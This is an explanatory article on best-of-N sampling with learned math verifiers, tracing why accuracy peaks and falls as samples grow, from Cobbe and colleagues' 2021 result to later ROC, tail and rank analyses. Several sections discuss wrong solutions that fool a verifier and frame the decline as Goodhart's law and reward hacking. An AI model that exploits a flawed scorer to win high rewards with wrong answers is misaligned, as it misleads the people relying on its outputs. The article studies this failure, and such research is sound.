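# When more samples hurt: the rise and fall of best-of-N accuracy with learned math verifiers, 2021 to 2025

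## How a verifier chooses among sampled solutions

Best-of-N selection is a way to get more correct answers from a language model without changing the model. A language model's output is partly random, so its solutions to the same problem vary, and some may be right where others are wrong. Best-of-N samples N solutions from this model, the *generator*, scores each one with a second model, the *verifier*, and submits the solution with the highest score. Many papers call the verifier a *reward model*, a term from reinforcement learning.

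Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) applied this arrangement to school mathematics at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and later studies of math mostly keep it. Cobbe and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of samples up to 400 per problem, then fell. The fall is surprising because an extra sample never removes a correct solution from the pool, so the problem must lie in how the verifier chooses.

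### Four solutions to one problem

The same paper introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. One of its example problems asks how much Jeff gets when he and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. The answer is 80 dollars. The table shows four candidate solutions, shortened from ones that Cobbe and colleagues print. The scores are made up.

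| Solution | Reasoning | Final answer | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 / 5 = 20 for Brad, and 20 × 4 for Jeff | 80 | 0.88 |
| B | Brad gets 100, so Jeff gets 4 × 100 | 400 | 0.35 |
| C | x + 4x = 100, so x = 25, and Jeff gets 4 × 25 | 100 | 0.61 |
| D | x + 4x = 100, so x = 20, and Jeff gets 4 × 20 | 80 | 0.93 |

The program submits D, a grader compares 80 with the reference answer, and the problem counts as solved. Now suppose B had scored 0.95. The program would submit 400 and fail, with two correct solutions sitting in the pool. This isn't far-fetched. For this very problem the smaller of the paper's two verifier set-ups, with 6 billion parameters in each model, did submit B's reasoning and the answer 400. (Cobbe and colleagues do not state whether a correct solution was among the samples it passed over.)

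A simpler method, *majority voting*, needs no verifier. It submits the most frequent final answer among the N samples, here 80 with two votes out of four. It works surprisingly well, and most studies include it as a baseline. A correct answer that appears in only two of a hundred samples will almost never win the vote, but a good verifier could still pick it out. Cobbe and colleagues also tried combining the two methods by taking a majority vote among only the highest-scoring solutions. Voting among the top three to five worked best with 100 samples, and voting among about the top 30 worked best with 3,200.

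### What the verifier learned from

Cobbe and colleagues drew 100 solutions from the generator for every training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained their verifier to output the probability that a solution is right. A verifier that learns only whether whole solutions succeed is an *outcome-level verifier*, which papers call an outcome reward model (ORM). Its labels are easy to produce, since a script can compare final answers. They are also slightly noisy, because a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning gets the same label as a sound one.

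A *step-level verifier* (PRM, for process reward model) learns from a label on each step of the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a solution positive, negative or neutral, up to the first wrong step. This produced roughly 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The problems came from MATH, a set of competition problems considerably harder than GSM8K. To get more training data, they moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and kept 500, drawn at random, for testing. Those 500, known as MATH500, are now the standard test set.

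Human labels are expensive, so other groups label steps automatically. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the usual method. A model continues the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any continuation ends in the right answer. This label measures whether the solution can still succeed from that point, not whether the step is sound.

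Some experiments use a *general-purpose reward model*, trained on people's preferences between chat answers, instead of a verifier trained on math. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used ArmoRM, which ranked high on a leaderboard for judging reasoning.

### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N needs a single score per solution, but a step-level verifier gives one for each step. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. The main alternative is to use the lowest step score.

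Multiplying the step scores and taking their minimum can select different solutions. Suppose a step-level verifier scores the two steps of solution A at 0.90 and 0.85, and each of the four steps of solution D at 0.92. The products are 0.77 for A and 0.72 for D, so multiplication selects A. The minimums are 0.85 and 0.92, so the minimum selects D. D loses under multiplication only because it has more steps, and Lightman and colleagues note this slight bias against long solutions. The bias had little effect on their accuracy. With 1,860 samples per problem, selecting by product gave correct answers to 78.2% of the 500 test problems and selecting by minimum 77.6%, a difference of three problems.

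The argument for using the minimum step score is that one wrong step invalidates a whole proof. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum for that reason, although the average did slightly better in its own comparison. There is still no standard choice. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for some of the verifiers it compares and the minimum for others, following each verifier's original paper.

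With automatic labels, there is little reason to use the product or the minimum of the step scores. If each score estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly, the last score already reflects all the earlier steps, and multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score alone did clearly better than the product or the minimum for verifiers of this type, but worse when the labels came from people or from a model judging each step. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) also reports the best results with the last score. A step-level verifier used this way works at test time much like an outcome-level one, whatever labels it was trained on.

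### Coverage sets the ceiling

Let p be the probability that a single sample solves a given problem. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one of them is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 0.1 this gives 10% at N = 1, 65% at N = 10 and 99.997% at N = 100. The share of problems in a test set for which at least one of the N samples is correct is the *coverage*. (Papers also write pass@N.)

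Putting a model's average accuracy into the formula overstates its coverage on the whole set, often badly. If the model solves half of the problems 20% of the time and the other half never, its average is again 10%, but its coverage at N = 10 is 45% and can never pass 50%. In a real example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves the average MATH problem 27% of the time. That would mean 96% coverage at ten samples if all problems were equally hard. Coverage calculated from the measured solve rates is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the set.

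A *selection curve* plots the accuracy of the submitted solutions against N. It can't rise above coverage, because the program can submit a correct solution only if the pool contains one. At N = 1 the two are equal, because the verifier has nothing to choose between. Iyengar writes the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the verifier selects a correct candidate when one exists. The first factor only grows with N, but the second can shrink because each new sample might be a wrong solution that gets the top score. The selection curve turns down where the second factor shrinks faster than the first grows.

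The gap between coverage and best-of-N accuracy comes from the verifier. Zhang and colleagues drew 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem from one 7-billion-parameter generator. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the samples, was 96.0%. With the same generator and N, their best verifiers reached 87.8% accuracy and the weakest verifier in the comparison reached 76.0%. Majority voting reached 84.2%, higher than eight of the twelve verifiers.

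Part of that gap comes from the grading rather than from bad judgement by the verifier. Graders check only the final answer, so a step-level verifier can lose a point by correctly marking down a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. How often this matters depends on the problems. When Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, over 90% had sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues did a similar check across four benchmarks and found flawed reasoning behind a substantial share of the correct answers, and that share grew as the problems got harder.

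### Rising, flat and falling curves

The figures below are fictitious percentages for one generator and three verifiers.

| N | Coverage | Verifier 1: still rising | Verifier 2: plateau | Verifier 3: peak, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | 70 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 100 | 85 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 69 | 62 | 57 |

A *plateau* is a curve that stops rising and does not fall. A *peak* is the N with the highest accuracy, provided that tests at larger N gave lower accuracy. An experiment that stopped at N = 100 would have shown the same rising curve for all three verifiers. Even with the last row, verifier 3's peak at 100 is only the best of the four values in the table, and the true maximum could lie anywhere between 10 and 1,000.

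The range of N tested is one of the first things to check in any claim about a peak in accuracy. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues stops at 64, so it could not have shown a decline that begins at 400. Lightman and colleagues went to 1,860, Cobbe and colleagues to 3,200, and Brown and colleagues to 10,000. The clearest real plateau is in the results from Brown and colleagues. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the largest accuracy gain from voting or the reward model over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

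Small declines are hard to interpret for two more reasons. First, one problem in MATH500 is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a fall of one point is only five problems. Brown and colleagues tested on 128 problems, each worth 0.8 points. Second, researchers usually draw one large pool of samples per problem and average over random subsets of it, instead of drawing fresh samples for every N. Small subsets of a pool of 1,860 can differ completely from one another, but subsets of 1,500 share most of their samples, and there is only one subset of 1,860. The right-hand end of the curve, where a decline would appear, therefore rests on close to a single draw.

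### Choosing the next step instead of the whole solution

Some papers use the name best-of-N for a different procedure, in which the verifier intervenes during generation. *Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) describes sampling N candidates for the first step, scoring them, keeping the best one, and repeating this for each subsequent step until there is a final answer. It calls this step-level beam search, while *KV-Rescue* (2026) calls it stepwise best-of-N.

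Step-by-step search is attractive because it saves compute. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) points out that whole-solution sampling generates the rest of a solution even if it goes wrong in the second line. But in a step-by-step search, the verifier's scores also affect what the generator writes. If a wrong step gets the top score, the generator continues from it, whereas a bad score in best-of-N over whole solutions can only spoil the final choice. The coverage formula doesn't apply to step-by-step search either, because there is no pool of N independent solutions.

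Step-by-step search and ordinary best-of-N can give similar results at small N. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight candidates at each step, kept the one their largest step-level verifier scored highest, and averaged 66.6% accuracy over seven benchmarks. Ordinary best-of-8, with the same generator and an outcome-level verifier of the same size, averaged 66.5%. Both results are labeled "@8", which means eight candidates per step in the search but eight complete solutions in best-of-8. The N at which accuracy peaks under one procedure is therefore little guide to where it will peak under the other.

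## The 2021 grade-school result: a peak at 400 samples

Cobbe and colleagues usually ran best-of-N with 100 samples per problem. The peak at 400 comes from one experiment that used many more, reported in a short paragraph and one panel of a figure.

### How they built the verifier

The generator and the verifier both started as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020. Cobbe and colleagues mainly used the versions with 6 billion (6B) and 175 billion (175B) parameters. The experiment with larger N used 6B models for both roles.

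The researchers first finetuned the generator on GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems for only two epochs, or passes over the data, to keep its solutions varied. When they trained a 6B model for 100 epochs, its accuracy with a single guess improved more or less steadily, but its coverage at 100 samples peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. The overtrained model had become overconfident and no longer wrote varied solutions.

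From this generator they drew the 100 labelled solutions per training problem, about 750,000 in all. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature sets how random the output is. At 0 the model always writes its likeliest next word.)

The verifier began as a copy of the finetuned generator with two added parameters, which scale and shift the model's output for one reserved token and so turn it into a score. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the verifier produces a score after every token of the solution. If v is the score after some token and y is the solution's label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, training pushes down the squared error

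(v − y)².

Over many solutions, this error is smallest when v equals the probability that a solution with this beginning will end in the right answer. The scores are therefore a running estimate of success. In one example from Cobbe and colleagues, the score starts high and falls after a clear mistake. Token-level scoring did better in their tests than a single score at the end. They don't say how they get a single ranking score from the running scores, though the score after the last token is the obvious candidate.

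Verifier training lasted one epoch. Half of the training mix was ordinary text prediction on the GSM8K solutions, because a verifier trained on both tasks did better than one trained only to score solutions.

Both models also used a calculator, a program that filled in the result whenever the generator wrote a sum in a special format. Cobbe and colleagues later found minor bugs in it that affect all the results in the paper. Fixing them raised verification accuracy by about one percentage point with the full training set. The same calculator ran at every N, so the bugs probably lowered the whole selection curve without changing its shape.

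### The rise to 400 and the fall after it

A finetuned 6B model that answered once solved 20.6% of the test problems. With 100 samples per problem, the 6B generator and verifier together did slightly better than a finetuned 175B model answering once, so adding the verifier improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. In its announcement of the work, OpenAI reported 55% for its system, against 60% for a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 who took the same test. The 55% must be for the 175B set-up, because OpenAI also reported that the system was nearly twice as accurate as a finetuned GPT-3, and the 6B set-up beat the finetuned 175B model only slightly.

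For the larger search, Cobbe and colleagues kept the 6B models and changed only the number of solutions they sampled for each test problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and fell beyond that. Their text doesn't give the accuracy at any point on this curve.

Cobbe and colleagues generally tested with 100 samples per problem because, they write, this captured most of the benefit of verification with a modest amount of computation. If so, the gain from 100 to 400 samples must have been small compared with the gain from 1 to 100, and the accuracy curve was already fairly flat when it reached its peak. GSM8K has about 1,000 test problems, so one evaluation at 100 samples per problem requires generating and scoring about 100,000 solutions. An evaluation at 400 samples requires about 400,000, and one at 3,200, the largest number they mention, requires about 3.2 million, more than four times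 as many as the verifier trained on.

Because the curve is flat near its peak, the missing accuracy figures matter more. Each test problem is worth about 0.1 percentage points. Suppose that going from 400 to 3,200 samples turned 30 problems from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Accuracy would fall by 10 problems, or about one point, but the chance variation in that difference is about √50, or 7 problems. A one-point fall could therefore easily be luck, while a fall of four or five points could not. It isn't clear from the text whether the actual fall was small enough to be luck.

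### The explanation, and how far they tested it

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. In machine learning, "adversarial" usually describes an input that somebody designed to make a model fail. Here, the generator wrote every sample without access to the verifier's scores. The word fits only because the program submits whichever solution scores highest, so a wrong solution with an inflated score can be chosen over a correct one.

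The paper reports no experiment testing this explanation. A direct check would have been to read the solutions that displaced correct ones on problems the system solved at N = 400 but missed at N = 3,200. The paper does not include this analysis, and it identifies no example as coming from the high-N end of the curve.

In an appendix, Cobbe and colleagues show five solutions with the verifier's scores. In one of the problems, a diamond jewel costs 2,000 dollars, a gold one costs 4/5 as much, and a silver one costs 400 dollars less than the gold. The gold jewel therefore costs 1,600 dollars, the silver one 1,200, and all three together 4,800. The solution subtracts the 400 from the price of the diamond jewel instead, which gives 1,600 for the silver one and 5,200 in total. The verifier accepted it. Cobbe and colleagues describe this as an occasional failure to match quantities with the things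 they belong to.

So wrong solutions can get high scores, and this one looks quite plausible on a quick read. But it is weak evidence about the fall in accuracy after 400 samples, because Cobbe and colleagues picked the five examples by hand, and the scores came from a 175B verifier, while the falling curve came from a 6B one.

Another experiment gives this explanation some indirect support. Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately, and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They concluded that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the solution thoroughly. A larger pool of samples is more likely to contain an exception to such heuristics. But these runs used N = 100, so they only suggest what could happen at larger N.

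### A verifier that trained on 100 solutions per problem

The verifier behind the curve that peaks at 400 samples was trained on the usual 100 solutions per problem, a detail that appears in a note under the paper's table of training settings but not in the main text. At test time, the search covered up to 32 times as many solutions per problem.

The verifier scores each solution by itself, so nothing in its input changes when N goes from 100 to 3,200. What changes is how rare a solution can be and still turn up. Imagine a kind of mistake that appears in one of every 1,000 solutions and always gets a higher score than any correct solution. (The rate is invented.) The chance that a pool contains at least one such solution is 1 − 0.999^N:

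| Samples per problem | Chance that the pool contains the mistake |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 400 | 33% |
| 3,200 | 96% |

In training, the same mistake would appear in about 750 of the 750,000 solutions. Scoring all of them wrongly would barely raise the verifier's average error, so training would do little to correct those scores. At N = 3,200, almost every problem would have at least one such solution in its pool, and one is enough to make the final answer wrong.

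This makes the mismatch a plausible cause, but 100 samples can't be a hard limit, because accuracy kept rising up to 400, four times the number of training solutions per problem. Training one verifier on 100 solutions per problem and another on, say, 1,000 would show whether the peak moves, but Cobbe and colleagues didn't do this. They did use 300 solutions per problem for both training and testing in a later experiment on dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting). However, they also made the training batches four times larger in that experiment, and they reported no selection curve for it.

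A second gap between training and testing exists at every N. The verifier was trained on solutions to the same problems the generator had been finetuned on, and because it started as a copy of the generator, it had also seen the reference answers. Cobbe and colleagues worried that a verifier could learn to recognise the right final answer instead of good reasoning, and they blame this for the poor results with small training sets. On a new test problem the verifier has no remembered answer to recognise, which could make it weaker in general and leave more mistakes for a wide search to find. This doesn't by itself explain why accuracy should turn down at 400 samples.

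### Letting the best-scoring solutions vote

The same part of the paper reports an experiment on voting among the highest-scoring solutions. Voting worked best with the top three to five solutions from a pool of 100 and about the top 30 from a pool of 3,200, so the best share of the pool fell from 3–5% to about 1%.

Letting the few top-scored solutions vote on the answer improved accuracy, which means that the verifier's first choice was often worse than the answer its first few choices agreed on. This was already true with 100 samples, when accuracy from picking the single top-scored solution was still rising. Overrated solutions at the top of the ranking were therefore a problem well before 400 samples. At larger N, they began to cause more wrong answers than the extra samples fixed.

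Voting helps because correct solutions to a problem all end in the same number, while a wrong solution with an unusual error and an inflated score usually gets only its own vote. Voting gives less protection when many samples share one mistake. For example, misreading the jewel problem by taking 400 off the diamond price gives 5,200, and if several of the top 30 solutions do this, their votes add up.

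Cobbe and colleagues don't state in their text how many points voting added, or whether a vote among the top 30 of 3,200 solutions did better than submitting the top solution out of 400. That comparison would show whether voting undoes the decline or only reduces it. They also found both the peak at 400 and the best numbers of voters by looking at test accuracy. GSM8K came with only a training set and a test set, so these settings were the best in hindsight on the same 1,000 or so problems.

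### What they did not plot

The peak at 400 samples was found with 6B models. Cobbe and colleagues write that accuracy rises up to 400 samples "at this scale", and they show no such curve for the 175B models. They don't explain the omission, but the likely reason is the compute required. They describe the 6B model as much more convenient for research, and even at N = 100 they trained and tested the 175B verifier only once, while the other results in that comparison come from three runs. A stronger verifier might move the peak past 400, or a stronger generator might make the fall smaller, but the paper doesn't include evidence that would settle either point.

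It is also unclear how many runs the curve is based on. The figure for the N = 100 comparison shows the mean and standard deviation over three runs, according to its caption, but the caption for the curve with the peak gives neither a number of runs nor a measure of spread. The note on training settings mentions "verifiers" in the plural, which could mean that there were several runs or could just be loose wording. Without a measure of spread, we can't tell whether a retrained verifier would also have peaked at 400, or at 200 or 800 instead.

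"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" does not repeat the curve for different amounts of training data. It does vary the number of training problems, and finds that the verifier helps only once there are enough of them, but it makes that comparison only at 100 samples per problem. The comparison therefore shows how much the size of the training set affects accuracy at one N, not where the peak would be with a smaller or larger set. The curve itself presumably comes from the full training set, though the text doesn't state this.

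The coverage curve is also missing. Cobbe and colleagues measured coverage at 100 samples while deciding how long to train the generator, but their text gives no figure for 400 or 3,200. Coverage limits the accuracy any verifier can reach, so without those figures we can't tell how many correct solutions the verifier was passing over at those sample counts, or whether a better one could have gained ten points or thirty.

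The verifier that produced the curve also followed the paper's default of training without dropout. Cobbe and colleagues found that dropout slightly improved verifiers with token-level scores and helped verifiers with a single score per solution much more. They did not check whether dropout moves the peak.

### Goodhart's law

Though the paragraph is short, it drew the attention of people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. They read it as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Here the measure is the verifier's score, which stands in for correctness. Taking the best of 3,200 solutions optimises the score much more than taking the best of 10. It's a good illustration because the experimenter sets the amount of optimisation with a single number, and a script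 can check whether the answer is correct, which is the real goal.

Some of these readers also thought Cobbe and colleagues had proposed voting as a remedy for the decline. That slightly overstates the paper, in which they introduce voting as a way to raise accuracy further and don't claim that it removes the decline. Another reader asked what the adversarial solutions looked like, but the paper doesn't describe them.

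## What makes a curve turn down, and at what N

Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall in accuracy after 400 samples to wrong solutions that fool the verifier. But in the simplest model of a verifier that is sometimes fooled, accuracy on a single problem doesn't fall. It keeps rising with N and levels off below 100%.

### A verifier that only accepts or rejects

Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p on each try. The verifier accepts or rejects each solution without scoring it, accepting a correct one with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The program submits a random accepted solution or, if the verifier rejects all N, a random rejected one.

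A sample is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Call the sum of the two s. The share of correct solutions is then pt/s among the accepted ones and p(1 − t)/(1 − s) among the rejected ones. The verifier rejects all N samples with probability (1 − s)^N, so the accuracy is

A(N) = [1 − (1 − s)^N] · pt/s + (1 − s)^N · p(1 − t)/(1 − s).

As N grows, the weight moves from the second fraction to the first. The first is larger whenever t is above f, so in that case accuracy rises at every step towards the limit

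pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

and never falls. With p = 0.6, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, it is 0.60 at N = 1, 0.74 at N = 2 and already within half a point of its limit, 0.82, at N = 5. If t is below f, accuracy falls from the first extra sample onwards. Neither case gives a peak. (Iyengar derives the same limit but counts a problem as failed when the verifier accepts nothing, so that version of the curve starts at pt, here 0.54.)

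### How an average over problems can still peak

Benchmark accuracy is an average over many problems, and a verifier can be good on most of them and bad on a few. In this example, 90% of the problems are like the one above. The other 10% are easy for the generator (p = 0.9), but the verifier never accepts a correct solution to them (t = 0) and rarely accepts a wrong one (f = 0.005). The table shows accuracy in percent.

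| N | Ordinary problems (90%) | Misjudged easy problems (10%) | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 90.0 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| 10 | 81.8 | 89.6 | 82.6 |
| 100 | 81.8 | 85.7 | 82.2 |
| 1,000 | 81.8 | 54.6 | 79.1 |
| 10,000 | 81.8 | 0.6 | 73.7 |

At small N, the verifier usually rejects every solution to a misjudged problem, so the program picks one at random and is right nine times out of ten. Only one sample in 2,000 is a wrong solution that the verifier accepts, but once the pool contains one, the program submits it. Average accuracy peaks because the gains on ordinary problems end within about ten samples, while the losses on the easy problems take thousands of samples to build up. In one real decline on competition math, accuracy also fell only on the easy problems.

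The peak in this example is at N = 9, but the fall would not be noticeable before several hundred samples. If f on the misjudged problems were ten times smaller, the peak would move only to N = 11, but accuracy would fall to 79% at about 10,000 samples instead of 1,000. So a change in the verifier can greatly shift the N at which a decline becomes visible while leaving the N with the highest accuracy almost unchanged.

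### What holds for any verifier on one problem

Real verifiers give graded scores. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives best-of-N accuracy for any scores from the verifier's ROC curve. For one problem, this curve plots the share T of correct solutions that score above a threshold against the share F of wrong ones that do, for every threshold. The slope at each point is how many times more likely a correct solution is than a wrong one to get a score equal to the threshold there.

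They prove that accuracy on the problem depends only on p and this curve. The formula is

If the N samples are independent, each is correct with probability p, and no two verifier scores tie, then choosing the highest-scoring sample gives accuracy A(N) = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, where ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)). Here F is the fraction of wrong samples that score above a given threshold, T(F) is the fraction of correct samples that score above the same threshold, and ψ(F) is the probability that a sample scores below it.

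Here ψ is the chance that a random sample scores below the threshold. A wrong solution is selected when the other N − 1 samples all score below it, and the integral adds up the chances of that.

If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, accuracy never falls as N grows. Concavity means that a higher score never makes a solution less likely to be correct, so a verifier can make many mistakes without causing a decline. Accuracy on a problem can fall only if, over some range of scores, a higher score makes a solution less likely to be correct. Benchmark accuracy is an average over problems, so it can fall only if accuracy falls on at least one of them. In the example above, it fell on the misjudged easy problems.

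Different parts of the ROC curve control the start and the end of the selection curve. The gain from the first sample to the second is

p(1 − p)(2·AUC − 1),

where AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one. This is a measure of average ranking ability. For the accept/reject verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, AUC is 0.8 (counting ties as half), and the formula gives the rise from 0.60 to 0.744. The limit at large N depends instead on the slope of the ROC curve at its left end, which only the highest-scoring solutions determine.

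A curve at small N is therefore a poor guide to accuracy at larger N. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, and any N up to which it has been tested, there are other verifiers whose curves are nearly identical up to that N but then fall to 0% or rise to 100%. A concave ROC curve rules out the fall to 0%, but not the rise to 100%.

They tested the formula by sampling 1,000 answers each to a small set of GSM8K questions and scoring them with Qwen3 and Llama models. Predicted and simulated accuracy agreed closely. This is a fairly easy test, because the ROC curves and the simulated best-of-N results came from the same answers, so it checks the algebra but not the formula's ability to forecast. On one question, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged.

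They also ran the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets with a small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, and two verifiers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B. On GSM8K the two verifiers performed the same at small N, and a clear gap opened at larger N. Both were ordinary language models prompted to rate answers from 0 to 10, not models trained as verifiers. The theorem also applies to trained verifiers, but these experiments don't measure how often their ROC curves fail to be concave.

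### Normally distributed scores and the crossover estimate

To say at what N a decline should come, one needs to know how the scores are distributed. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked through the case in which the scores of correct and of wrong solutions to a problem each follow a normal distribution. Accuracy then rises at first and later falls under two conditions:

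- the correct solutions have the higher mean score, and
- the wrong solutions have the wider spread (standard deviation).

The higher mean helps at small N. At large N the spread matters more, because the highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. The top wrong score therefore climbs faster than the top correct score and eventually overtakes it. Setting the two equal gives

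mean_c + spread_c · √(2 ln N) = mean_w + spread_w · √(2 ln N),

with c for correct and w for wrong. Write r for the gap in means divided by the difference in spreads. Solving for N gives the crossover estimate

N* = exp(r²/2).

N* is about 90 for r = 3, about 400 for r = 3.46 and about 3,000 for r = 4. The estimate is very sensitive to r because r is squared inside an exponential. Raising r from 3.46 by 10% increases N* to about 1,400, and lowering it by 10% reduces N* to about 130.

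Yano and colleagues caution that N* is a leading-order estimate of where the top wrong score catches up with the top correct one, not the exact N with the highest accuracy. In their simulations, with solve rates from 5% to 50%, N* agreed well with the best N. That can't be true in general, though, as a worked case shows. Let p = 0.5, with a spread of 1 for correct scores and 2 for wrong ones, so that r is simply the gap in means. Numerical integration gives these values:

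| r | N* | N with the highest accuracy | Accuracy there | Accuracy at N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | about 10 | 87% | 79% |
| 3.46 | 400 | about 12 | 92% | 80% |
| 4 | 3,000 | about 17 | 96% | 82% |

In this case accuracy peaks far before N*, and the peak moves only from about 10 to about 17 samples. But N* does track the decline, because in each row accuracy has fallen to about 80% when N reaches N*. That point moves from 90 samples to 3,000, so a modest improvement in the verifier lets N grow more than thirtyfold before accuracy falls that far. An experiment with noisy measurements and a coarse grid of N will often report a peak somewhere on the nearly flat stretch between the true peak and N*, so the reported peak can move a long way too. For the same reason, the peak at 400 in the 2021 experiment is not evidence that r was 3.46 for that verifier.

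### Do real scores look like this?

Yano and colleagues checked the two conditions on the solutions that Brown and colleagues released, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs, covering math and code. They scored these with six general-purpose reward models. Correct solutions had the higher mean score in 89% of the cases they counted, and both conditions held in 71%.

If the normal model were right, accuracy would eventually decline on most problems, but average accuracy kept rising. With the smallest model in the comparison, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% at 32 samples to 37.3% at 8,192. On the subset that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking (accuracy rises and then falls), it fell from 15.8% to 3.7% over the same range. Gains on the other problems outweighed this loss, the reverse of what happens in the mixture example.

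The shape of the scores explains part of the gap between the 71% and the rising average. For this reward model's scores on MATH solutions from the Pythia-12B generator, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in 45% of cases for correct solutions and 23% for wrong ones. A wider spread raises the risk of a decline only if it extends towards high scores. On GSM8K, the wrong solutions' scores were skewed towards low values for all six reward models, so much of their extra spread came from solutions with very low scores, which best-of-N never selects.

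Yano and colleagues also turned N* into a stopping rule, estimating the two distributions from the scores without knowing which solutions were correct. At 8,192 samples, the rule raised accuracy on the reward-hacking subset from 3.7% to 7.9%, only half the accuracy at 32 samples. Over all problems, it used 28% fewer samples with no change in accuracy.

### Reading the turn from the top of the ranking

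Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, do without any assumption about the distribution of scores. They rank a problem's solutions by score and let Q(u) be the chance that a solution at rank u is correct, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The top-ranked of N samples has a rank with density N·u^(N−1), so

A(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

The same identity holds when accuracy and Q are both averaged over problems. Gui and colleagues prove that the selection curve can't have more turns than Q. If Q rises throughout, accuracy never falls, and if Q rises and then falls, the selection curve has at most one peak. This agrees with the result of Dorner and colleagues for a single problem, since Q rises throughout exactly when the ROC curve is concave.

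The N at which accuracy peaks depends largely on the rank at which Q turns down. The gain from one more sample depends mainly on the slope of Q near rank N/(N + 1), so a turn at rank u has its strongest effect at about N = u/(1 − u). A turn at the 75th percentile matters most at N = 3, and one at the 99th at N = 99. For the normal distributions in the table above with r = 3, the odds that a solution is correct start to fall at a score of 4. About 9% of samples score higher, so the rule gives N = 10, which is the true peak. With r = 4 the rule gives 20, and the true peak is about 17. In both cases the rule is a much better guide to the peak than N*.

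The shape of the scoring errors can matter more than their size. Gui and colleagues analysed scores that equal true quality plus independent random error, with the same error distribution for right and wrong solutions. Normally distributed errors never cause a decline, however large they are. Errors from a heavy-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces very large errors, eventually bring accuracy back down to its value at N = 1. With a generator that is right half the time, they calculated the best N as 5, 11 and 22 to 24 for three such distributions, ordered from heaviest tail to lightest. Tripling the size of the errors hardly changed these values.

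For a test on real data, they drew 256 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH500 and GSM8K and scored them with four general-purpose reward models. Seven of the eight selection curves peaked before N = 256, for example at N = 12 to 24 on GSM8K. But the later drops were at most 0.7 percentage points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

They found one clear decline on math, when they gave a reward model, Tulu-3 8B, the solution without the question. Accuracy on MATH500 peaked at N = 4 and fell 6 points by N = 256 (confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8). Q turned down, as the theorem requires. The top 1% of solutions were correct 3.1 points less often than the average solution, whereas with the question included they were correct 5.4 points more often. Replacing the missing question with a placeholder in the usual chat format removed the clear decline for the same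 solutions, so the input format was part of the cause.

This method can describe the curve for any N up to the number of labelled solutions per problem, but it can't predict a decline beyond that. A defect that affects only the top share δ of the ranking changes accuracy at N by at most N·δ. A defect in the top 0.01% can therefore lower accuracy by at most one percentage point at N = 100, but it could ruin the results at N = 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool can rule out such a defect.

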